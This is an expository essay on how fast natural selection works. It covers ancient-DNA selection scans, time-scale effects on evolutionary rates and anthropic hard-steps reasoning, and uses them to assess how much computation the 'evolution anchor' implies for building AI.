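Competition matters even in a constant environment. If a wood has nest holes for 50 pairs of birds, a gene that helps birds seize holes will spread, but the wood will still hold only 50 pairs once every bird has it. *The stagnation paradox* points out that this happens even in Lenski's flasks. The evolved bacteria easily beat their ancestor in competition, but a flask of them alone contains fewer cells than a flask of the ancestor, partly because the evolved cells are larger.

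Populations sometimes grow as they adapt. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks argues that dairy-farming peoples multiplied partly because some of them carried gene variants that let adults digest milk. But relative fitness can rise without any population growth, so it does not measure how much better an organism has become at living.

Traits also often fail to change as predicted, which biologists call the stasis paradox. The baboons evolved more slowly than their genetic variance predicted, possibly because changes in their environment hid the genetic response. Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues (2017) found in *Bigger Is Fitter?* that heavier animals in a population of snow voles did better, but the population was evolving towards lower weight. The association between weight and success was misleading. A vole in good condition may be both heavy and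 successful without its weight causing its success.

Researchers have seldom measured how much mean fitness rises in the wild. *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field* notes that many populations have adapted to poisons, predators or drought within 5 to 20 generations, but that the pace under ordinary conditions remains unclear.

### Selection in ancient human DNA

Geneticists can now track individual human genetic variants over thousands of years. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 6,438 living people and 15,836 ancient people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. DNA from 10,016 of the ancient people had not been reported before.

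The main difficulty is migration. Farmers from Anatolia and later herders from the steppe brought their own variants into Europe, so a variant could become common there without benefiting its carriers. Akbari and colleagues therefore measured how similar each pair of people was across the whole genome. For each of 9.7 million variants, they then tested whether knowing when people lived helped to predict who carried it, after accounting for this similarity. A variant that selection favours should keep becoming more common in all the populations, whatever their ancestry.

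They found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99%. The median advantage or disadvantage outside HLA, a cluster of immune genes, was 0.86% per generation, with a range of 0.43% to 4.3%. At a looser threshold, where half of the signals are expected to be false, they found 7,689 places outside HLA, which implies at least 3,800 real cases.

Variants that affect the blood, immunity and inflammation were strongly over-represented among the clearest signals of selection, but variants that affect the brain and mental health were not. Selection on the brain may instead have acted through many variants with tiny effects. Akbari and colleagues combined many such variants into scores that predict traits in living people. The score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, mostly before 2,000 years ago, but the score for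 brain volume showed no trend.

The rise in the first score is hard to interpret. There are no intelligence test results from the Bronze Age, and many of the variants in the score also affect body fat and diabetes, so selection may have favoured them for another reason. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* stresses that the results do not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter.

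### The dispute over migration

Earlier scans had found far fewer cases, and no single study of ancient DNA had found more than 21. Five of those scans had reported 38 places in the genome outside HLA, but only 18 of these passed the new test. Akbari and colleagues attribute most of the other 20 to population mixing that the earlier studies had not fully corrected for.

The genetic score for height appeared to change over time, with odds of more than 10¹⁵⁰ to one against chance, but the trend was no longer significant after correcting for ancestry.

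The new method could have the same weakness in a subtler form, so Akbari and colleagues looked for independent signs that their signals were real. The higher a variant scored on their test, the more likely it was to affect some trait in living people, up to about five times the background rate. This pattern did not appear in simulations with migration but no directional selection. They also repeated some of their tests on polygenic scores using trait data from East Asia, where the history of migration is different, and got similar results.

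Simon and Coop (2024), in *The contribution of gene flow, selection, and genetic drift*, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They split the past 5,500 years in Britain into periods and tested whether variants that rose in one period tended to keep rising in later ones, as selection would cause but drift would not. After accounting for migration, they found no such tendency. In Bohemia, migration accounted for about 90% of the change in variant frequencies. Using the parts of the British genome where linked selection should be strongest, they estimated that linked selection contributed about 3% of the total frequency change.

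The two results are compatible. Akbari and colleagues attribute only 2.16% of all the change in variant frequencies to directional selection. Migration and drift changed the frequency of almost every variant in the genome, so selection could have acted on thousands of variants and still account for only about 2% of the total change.

The number of weakly selected variants is less certain. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) tested 7,244 people from five parts of the world and found only 24 signals of selection in Europe, as reported in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*. They think most of the difference between scans comes from where each team sets its threshold, since the scans rank places in the genome in a similar order. Their test had only about a 50% chance of detecting a 2% advantage in Europe, so it would miss most variants near the median of 0.86%.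 Mixing between populations can also hide past selection, which *The persistence and loss of hard selective sweeps amid admixture* investigates with 708 ancient genomes. The strongest few dozen signals therefore look secure, several hundred selected variants is a reasonable estimate, and 3,800 is much more speculative.

### Selection that changes direction

A variant with an advantage of 0.86% rises from 1% to 99% of a population in about 1,070 generations, or 27,000 years. If hundreds of variants had been rising at this rate for tens of thousands of years, many would now be universal in one part of the world and absent in another. Geneticists have found only a handful of such differences.

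Akbari and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the strength of selection on a variant seldom stays the same for long. About a third of the favoured variants are the original human versions, and another third are roughly ten times older than they would be if selection had always favoured them as strongly as it did recently. Only the remaining third could be new mutations that have become steadily more common since they arose.

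The other explanation is that the past 10,000 years were unusual. Hawks and colleagues argued in 2007 that human evolution had sped up because farming brought new foods and diseases, while larger populations produced more mutations. Akbari and colleagues found that selection on immune traits was stronger in the Bronze Age than before, which supports this argument. Both explanations are probably partly right. Hawks also points out that a test that assumes constant selection will miss many variants whose advantage came and went.

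Some reversals are visible in the data. One version of the gene *TYK2* greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis in people with two copies. It rose from almost zero to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%, perhaps because tuberculosis had become common. The measured rate depends on which dates one compares:

| Period | Change in frequency | Rate per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
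| 9,000 to 3,000 years ago | up 9 percentage points | 1.5 points |
| 3,000 years ago to today | down 6 points | 2 points |
| 9,000 years ago to today | up 3 points | 0.33 points |

Samples from only the first and last dates would give a rate a fifth or a sixth as high as the rates at which the variant actually changed in frequency.

### Why long intervals give slower rates

The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich found the same pattern in measurements of bodies. In *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, he expresses rates in haldanes, the number of standard deviations by which a trait changes per generation, and argues that a rate means little without the interval over which it was measured. According to *Fluctuating selection*, measured rates are roughly inversely proportional to the length of the interval, up to 10 million generations. The total change is therefore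 about the same over short and long intervals. If a trait typically differs by 10% between two samples, the rate is 1% per generation over ten generations but only 0.00001% per generation over a million.

*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* gives two reasons biologists have proposed for why measured rates are lower over longer intervals. Longer intervals contain more reversals that cancel out, and dividing the change by a longer interval gives a smaller rate. The second reason is arithmetical, but dividing by a longer interval would not lower the rate if change accumulated steadily, because the total change would then grow in proportion to the interval.

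Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues (2011), in *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts*, studied how body size diverged over intervals of up to 360 million years. Over intervals shorter than about a million years, sizes fluctuated within limits and the changes did not accumulate. Over longer intervals, divergence grew with time. The best-fitting model combined these fluctuations with rare, large and lasting bursts of change. Uyeda and colleagues suggest that the fluctuations follow local conditions and that a burst occurs when a lineage moves permanently into a different way of life.

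*Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* (O'Meara and Beaulieu, 2024) attributes much of the pattern to measurement error, which inflates rates more the shorter the interval. Suppose two samples of fossil teeth differ in average size by 2% only because each sample is small. If the samples are ten years apart, the teeth seem to have grown by 0.2% a year. If they are a million years apart, the same error has a negligible effect on the rate.

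To test this, O'Meara and Beaulieu took the 5,886 comparisons that Uyeda and colleagues had used and randomly shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals. A curve fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6% of the variation in the real rates, almost as much as the 86.9% explained by a curve fitted to the real data. Knowing the time elapsed therefore helps very little in predicting the amount of change.

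However, shuffling does not prove that the changes are errors. If body size really fluctuates within fixed limits, the amount of change also depends little on the interval, and the shuffled data would look just as similar to the original. Error probably explains much of the pattern in old fossil measurements, but it cannot explain the fruit flies, whose genes shifted in parallel in ten separate cages.

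### Extending a short-term rate over millions of years

Rates of evolution measured over a few generations cannot be reliably extrapolated over thousands. Suppose a bird species 10 centimetres long grows 5% longer over ten generations of drought, or about 0.5% per generation. At that rate, it would be longer than the observable universe after about 13,000 generations. The same mistake is easy to make when the result is less obviously absurd.

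In the ancient DNA, the genetic score for lighter skin rose by 1.8 standard deviations in 10,000 years, or about 400 generations. At that rate, it would have risen by more than 1,000 standard deviations over the 240,000 generations since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Selection could raise the score only until the variants for lighter skin were common or people had enough vitamin D.

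The number of selected variants is just as hard to extend back to the split. A variant with an advantage of 0.86% takes roughly 2,000 generations to spread from a very low frequency to everyone. If 479 such variants had always been spreading at once, one would have reached everyone about every four generations, for a total of 57,000 since the split. With 3,800 at once, the total would be about 460,000. Comparing proteins gave an estimate of 4,900, but this left out regulatory DNA. The larger figures could be right only if the variants had kept their advantage until they reached everyone, and the scarcity of completed sweeps in recent human history suggests that most did not.

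Lenski's bacteria provide the best test, because their environment hardly changed. They would go through about 2.4 billion generations in a million years. If fitness kept rising as fast as it did in the first 2,000 generations, it would reach about 300,000 times the ancestor's in that time. An ancestor that divided once an hour would have descendants that divided every hundredth of a second. The power law predicts only 4.7 times the ancestor's fitness. Even that may be too high. If all the gain came from faster growth, the descendants would divide about every 13 minutes, and *E. coli* takes about 20 minutes in the richest laboratory food.

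Short-term measurements are better evidence of how fast selection can work than of how much it has achieved. They make the strictest speed limits hard to believe, as does the high share of selective deaths among *Arabidopsis* plants. Selection was therefore probably strong enough to go faster than the slow averages from genomes and fossils. For most of the time, it was following conditions that changed back and forth, or working on populations that had few large improvements available.

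## What one successful history can show about how hard the search was

Any species that asks how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did, whether intelligence appears on nearly every planet with life or on one in a trillion. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only where certain outcomes have occurred. Evolution on Earth may therefore have searched much less than it would usually take to produce intelligence.

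Suppose only one Earth-like planet in a million produces intelligence. A programmer who simulated one Earth after another would need a million attempts on average. At 10⁴¹ FLOP each, Cotra's figure for all animal nervous systems, the total would be 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom consider an extreme case in which only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ succeeds, which would raise the total to 10¹⁰⁴¹ FLOP.

### Reasoning from our own existence

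Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in your reference class, which might be humans or all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which is usually combined with SSA, your existence also favours hypotheses on which there are many observers.

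Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA, heads and tails are equally likely before you learn your room number. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are, so learning your number raises the probability of heads to 100/101. Under SIA, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number cancels this, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

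Under SSA, the fact that we evolved can't show whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, because all evolved observers come from planets where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, the same fact is overwhelming evidence that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. Even if all other evidence favoured the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hypothesis is false.

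SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution, however. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would arise on a planet as old as ours, and an earlier civilisation might have colonised the Earth before we appeared. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not vastly rarer.

The trouble with SIA is that if you give any probability at all to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, then under SIA you must be certain that you live in one. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, object that SIA would also support almost any bizarre theory that includes enough observers.

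*The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science* argues that science already relies on something like the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). In a large enough universe, freak observers will make every possible observation, so a measurement can count against a theory only if we assume that we are probably not freaks. The main difficulty with SSA is that its answers can depend on the choice of reference class.

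Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the choice of reference class does not affect the conclusion if the class is large enough for the question. Suppose there are *N* suitable planets, each with a chance *q* of producing observers. On their approach, our existence supports each value of *q* in proportion to the chance that at least one planet succeeds:

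1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If there are 10²⁴ planets, roughly the number of stars in the observable universe, our existence supports a *q* of one in 10²⁰ as strongly as a *q* of one in ten, but it supports one in 10³⁰ about a million times less strongly. The correction to Cotra's figure is then unlikely to be much more than 24 orders of magnitude, which would raise it to 10⁶⁵ FLOP. In an infinite universe, the correction would have no such limit.

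### Intelligence that evolved more than once

Selection effects can hide luck only in events that observers needed in order to exist. Observers need intelligent ancestors but not intelligent octopuses, so if octopus intelligence had only a one-in-a-million chance of evolving on a planet like ours, we would be very unlikely to find it here.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they remember, use tools and communicate visually. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be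 as intelligent as non-human great apes.

These cases are good evidence that on Earth it was not extremely hard to get from a simple nervous system to a brain that can learn, remember and use tools. They provide no such evidence about earlier steps, such as the origins of life, complex cells and neurons, because all these animals inherited the results of those steps from the same ancestors. Each of those steps could have taken extraordinary luck.

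The common ancestor may also have had some less obvious feature that made intelligence possible. Eyes evolved perhaps 40 separate times, but all of them use proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. The lineages also shared a planet, so a lucky climate or asteroid impact could have helped all of them.

We also learn little from repeated evolution about the last step, from tool-using animals to people. Crow and octopus brains might work in ways that could never be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess but do little else. The absence of other living species at our level is weak evidence that the step is hard, because the first species to reach it might usually find itself alone. People took over the niche of dominant tool-user and may have driven the other human species extinct.

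Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, suggest that the two hardest steps were the genetic code and symbolic language. Each code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code. For example, cells read DNA with molecular machinery that the DNA encodes, so the two had to become established together. This is a conjecture, but both steps fall outside the part of evolution that crows and octopuses repeated.

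### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that the time intelligence took to appear on Earth is roughly similar to the Sun's lifetime, although nothing obvious connects the two. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took much longer, most planets would never produce it, and the rare successes would tend to come late in their stars' lives. Carter thought the second explanation more likely, and proposed that our evolution depended on a few hard steps, each of which would take longer on average than the whole time available.

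The economist Robin Hanson explained the consequences with an analogy. Suppose people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear only about those who succeed. Three of the locks would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In successful attempts, each of these three takes roughly 15 to 20 minutes on average, as would a lock that normally takes a million years. Such a hard lock is about equally likely to open in any minute of the hour, so its average time in successful attempts depends on the time limit and the number of other hard locks.

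In Carter's model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. If a planet is habitable for a total time *L*, the average time left after the last step is *L*/(*n* + 1), which is also the average gap between steps. The Earth will probably stay habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, out of a total of about 5.5 billion. The table shows what the model predicts for a planet where intelligence did evolve:

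| Hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Chance of at least 1.1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.42 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1 in 5 billion |

Carter originally proposed one or two hard steps because he assumed that life could last as long as the Sun. Later authors have preferred four to six because they estimate that life has less time left. If the model is right, evolution can't have needed hundreds of hard steps, but we can't tell from the timing how hard each step was.

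Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, using the dates of four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. Before considering the dates, they treated every order of magnitude from a few minutes to 10¹⁹ years as equally likely for each transition's average waiting time. The dates raised from 61% to 98.6% their probability that a planet like Earth has less than a one-in-10¹² chance of producing intelligence. Since the starting assumptions alone made this 61% likely, the choice of 10¹⁹ years as the upper limit matters a great deal. The conclusion largely disappears under the self-indication assumption (SIA).

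Life seems to have appeared early, but this is weaker evidence that it starts easily than it looks, because life had to begin before anyone could observe it. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* recalls a 2002 paper which argued that the early start suggests an easy one. Suppose life took 0.5 billion years to appear, out of the 4.5 billion before we did. Under a formula that Brewer and colleagues discuss, a start that early is only about 3.3 times as probable at the best-fitting rate of life's appearance as it would be if life were almost impossibly rare.

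The model also assumes that progress is permanent. If catastrophes can undo a step, planets that complete the remaining steps quickly are more likely to succeed. Shulman and Bostrom note that Carter's method would then underestimate the number of hard steps, though they think the effect is modest at plausible rates of catastrophe. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends the model to cover such setbacks.

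### Waiting for oxygen

Carter could think of no particular reason why intelligence should have been delayed if it evolves easily. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that it could not evolve until the environment changed, because humans could not have lived on Earth much earlier. The air contained almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen reached roughly its present level only about 400 million years ago. People need more than half the present level to live somewhere permanently, so the Earth has been reliably habitable for us for only the last 9% of its history.

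Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did. Only three such species are known. If they had lived a billion years ago and died out, biologists would probably never have discovered that this step happened twice. In other cases, the first species to evolve an ability may have filled the niche and prevented others from evolving it.

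Hanson replies in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that this leaves a coincidence unexplained. The main steps in life's history seem to be about equally spaced, and the typical gap is close to the time the Earth has left. Mills and colleagues give an average gap of 0.84 billion years for the five most popular candidate steps, and a shortest gap of at least 0.5 billion years.

But hard steps are evenly spaced only on average. If the four gaps between five hard steps averaged 0.84 billion years, the chance that all four lasted at least 0.5 billion years would be only about 7%. The real spacing is more regular than the model would usually produce, so it doesn't strongly support hard steps. People also chose the candidate steps after seeing the dates.

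The steps could have been hard even if oxygen explains the delay. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that two of the transitions could begin only once there was enough oxygen, they still found a more than 60% probability that intelligence had less than a one-in-10¹² chance of evolving. Mills and colleagues' argument removes much of the reason to believe in hard steps, but they don't claim to have disproved them, and they accept that the rise of oxygen might itself have been unlikely.

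### How large the correction could be

In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil asked whether selection effects make the evolution anchor useless as an upper bound, because the estimate would have to be divided by an unknown and possibly tiny probability of success. The AI researcher John Schulman replied that a million separate attempts are much less useful than one attempt that runs a million times longer.

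In Carter's model, extending one attempt takes less computation than repeatedly starting again, because each fresh start loses the steps already completed. If success takes n hard steps, doubling the time multiplies a small chance of success by 2ⁿ. With six equally hard steps and a one-in-a-million chance on Earth, running for about 18 times as long would raise the chance to one half. That would take about 2 × 10⁴² FLOP, instead of 10⁴⁷ for repeated fresh starts.

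Erdil applied this to Hanson's model of how civilisations spread through space, which he took to imply roughly one success per 10²⁰ planets. The correction is then about 20/*n* orders of magnitude, or two for ten hard steps, about three for six, and twenty for one. Ahuja and Schmidt summarise the result as a correction of zero to six orders of magnitude, which gives 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP, and stress that it depends heavily on Hanson's model.

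However, the anchor covers only the period since the first neurons, and a programmer who starts with simulated neurons does not have to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells. Only luck after that point should raise the estimate. If just one hard step came after the first neurons, running the search for longer would work no better than restarting it, and a one-in-a-million chance would again make the search a million times larger.

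Erdil suggests that this period may have included no hard steps that matter for AI. If the abilities behind general intelligence arose in the last 10 million years, they arose suspiciously fast for a hard step, because with six hard steps in 5.5 billion years, a particular one has only about a 1% chance of taking 10 million years or less. But this assumes that only our recent ape ancestors could have taken the step. If many other animals could have taken it too, it may have been possible for hundreds of millions of years before it happened. Shulman and Bostrom conclude only that there has probably been at most one hard step since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

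A single hard step, such as language, therefore remains possible, and we can't tell from its timing how unlikely it was. Larger brains evolved repeatedly, so a huge correction for that earlier growth is implausible, but we have no comparable evidence for this last step.

### A search that was not aiming at intelligence

A programmer could also need far less computation than evolution used, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Intelligence at our level may be rare partly because it is seldom an advantage, rather than because it is hard to build. Most species were under little pressure to become more intelligent, and *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) points out that the lineages that have survived longest have nothing like general intelligence. This weakens the biologist Ernst Mayr's argument that intelligence must be improbable because only one of some 50 billion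 species evolved it at our level.

A programmer could select for intelligence directly, using tests that gradually get harder. Shulman and Bostrom add that a programmer could notice when a population was stuck with a mediocre design and avoid mutations that had already proved fatal. A reduction of ten orders of magnitude, the middle of the three figures they considered possible, would lower the estimate from 10⁴⁷ to 10³⁷ FLOP, more than cancelling a millionfold correction for luck.

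Better tests could also make some hard steps easier. Two mutations that help only in combination would take about 125 million generations to spread among 20,000 people. If a test gave each mutation a 1% advantage on its own, both would spread in about half a million generations. This works only if the programmer can recognise partial progress. If a code and its interpreter are useless until both exist, a programmer who does not already know what they should look like may have nothing to reward.
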